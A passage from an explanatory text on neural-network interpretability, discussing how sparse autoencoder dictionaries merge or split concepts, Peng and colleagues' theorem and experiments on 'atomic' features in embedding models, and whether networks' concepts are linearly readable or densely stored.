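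A dictionary can also merge several concepts into one output. In Peng and colleagues' autoencoder with 4,096 directions, one output responded to data transformation, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest autoencoder had a separate output for each. Conversely, one concept can be split across several outputs. A 512-direction autoencoder had one output for words beginning with "a", which responded to at least 88% of the examples in each of four groups, such as words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 directions, the corresponding output responded to only 24–39% of the examples in three of the groups, because other outputs responded to those words instead. With 131,072 directions, one output again covered words beginning with "a" and responded to at least 93% of the examples in each group.

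The number of active outputs is no better as an estimate of k, because it is a setting in a TopK autoencoder and depends on the penalty for active outputs in other types. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active outputs in their smallest autoencoders and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller autoencoders too, the output for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Too low a setting evidently forces an autoencoder to merge concepts that often occur together.

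Good test scores do not confirm the count either. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Suppose we nevertheless used the largest of these autoencoders as a proxy for the network's concepts, with m = 131,072, k = 128 and d = 4,096. No linear readout could then be error-free, because the simple rank inequality from the section on worst-case readout requires about 44,000 dimensions. But if the directions were random and all active values were 1, a threshold of 0.5 would detect any single concept with an error rate of about 0.2%. Reading all concepts at once would produce about 300 false alarms per input. Whether the concepts count as linearly accessible would therefore still depend on how many of them the network reads and how many errors it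 tolerates.

Counts based on a standard autoencoder could also make a network's concepts look more accessible than they are. The autoencoder selects its active outputs from a single set of weighted sums, so it would tend to miss any concepts that the network stored too densely to be detected that way.

### A test for atomic features

Peng and colleagues test predictions about how dictionaries of different sizes should be related, so they do not need to know m. As in their uniqueness proof in the section on superposition, they assume that activations have the form Wz, with sparse, nonnegative concept values and a margin γ. They call the concepts "atomic" because of that proof. Under these assumptions, some decoder can recover the concepts, but it need not be linear.

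Their main theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every concept. Such a dictionary should still contain the most common concepts if it has the right sparsity and reconstructs the activations nearly as well as possible for its size. More precisely, a dictionary with s directions that meets these conditions approximately recovers concept i if the share of inputs on which concept i is active is at least a constant times the combined shares of all concepts beyond the s most common. The theorem assumes that no two concepts always occur together, although their separate theorem for hierarchies relaxes this assumption.

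They tested three predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They used TopK autoencoders, and the full training data contained 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Directions in a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of 4,096 directions had a match in each of five larger dictionaries |
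| Dictionaries trained on different texts share directions | 26–59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow concepts | Recovery of word beginnings, places and species was best on average in the two largest sizes |

Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 131,072 random vectors in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.08 with a given direction. Principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, are a less demanding comparison because they mix all the patterns in the data and so can change a lot when the texts change.

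The first result contradicts the common view that larger autoencoders simply replace broad concepts with narrower ones. But the theorem does not predict a figure like 70%. If the frequency of concepts falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of only about √s concepts, up to a constant, for a dictionary of size s, or around 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that dictionaries recover many more concepts than this guarantee covers. The experiments therefore confirm the direction of the predictions, though stable patterns in the texts might produce similar overlaps without atomic concepts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest dictionaries matched between the two models at a correlation of 0.7. This is notable for separately trained models, but more than 90% of the features did not match at that level.

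The results are more informative about encoding than about accessibility. They support the idea that many common concepts have stable directions, and the autoencoders could evidently detect those concepts with one set of weighted sums and a comparison. They provide no information about concepts that such an encoder misses. The tested vectors are also final outputs, which no later layer takes as input, so the next-layer argument does not apply to them. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

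### Is linear readout enough?

On one reading of the evidence, linear readout suffices for the concepts a network uses. The next-layer argument supports this reading, as do the constructions for computing in superposition, which all begin by reading concepts linearly with a small error. In the tests on language models described earlier, linear probes on raw activations did about as well as more complicated methods. But most of those tests used concepts that researchers had thought of in advance, and few used unfamiliar combinations.

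The other reading is that networks store additional concepts so densely that linear tools cannot recover them. Compressed sensing shows that activations have room for such storage, and the three-neuron example shows that one block can decode a concept that no linear probe detects. Vompa's iterative autoencoders reconstructed CLIP's activations better than a single pass did, as we would expect if linear selection misses something. But better reconstruction does not identify a missed concept, and Vompa writes that it is unknown how much language models use such storage.

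A single layer might keep the concepts in current use linearly accessible and store others more densely. Linear accessibility seems the better default assumption for concepts that affect the next step, because the network would need extra neurons or layers to decode them from dense storage. The assumption is much less secure for concepts that the network only carries forward.

To establish dense storage, researchers would need to find a concept that sparse inference recovers from a network's activations but a linear probe on the same activations misses, even when the probe's training data include all relevant combinations. They would also have to show that changing the concept's value in those activations changes the output as expected. Finding that a linear probe succeeds only at a later layer is not enough, since the network may have computed the concept between the two layers. The previous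 section gave a simpler explanation for the colours of the pieces in the Othello network, which once looked like a good candidate.
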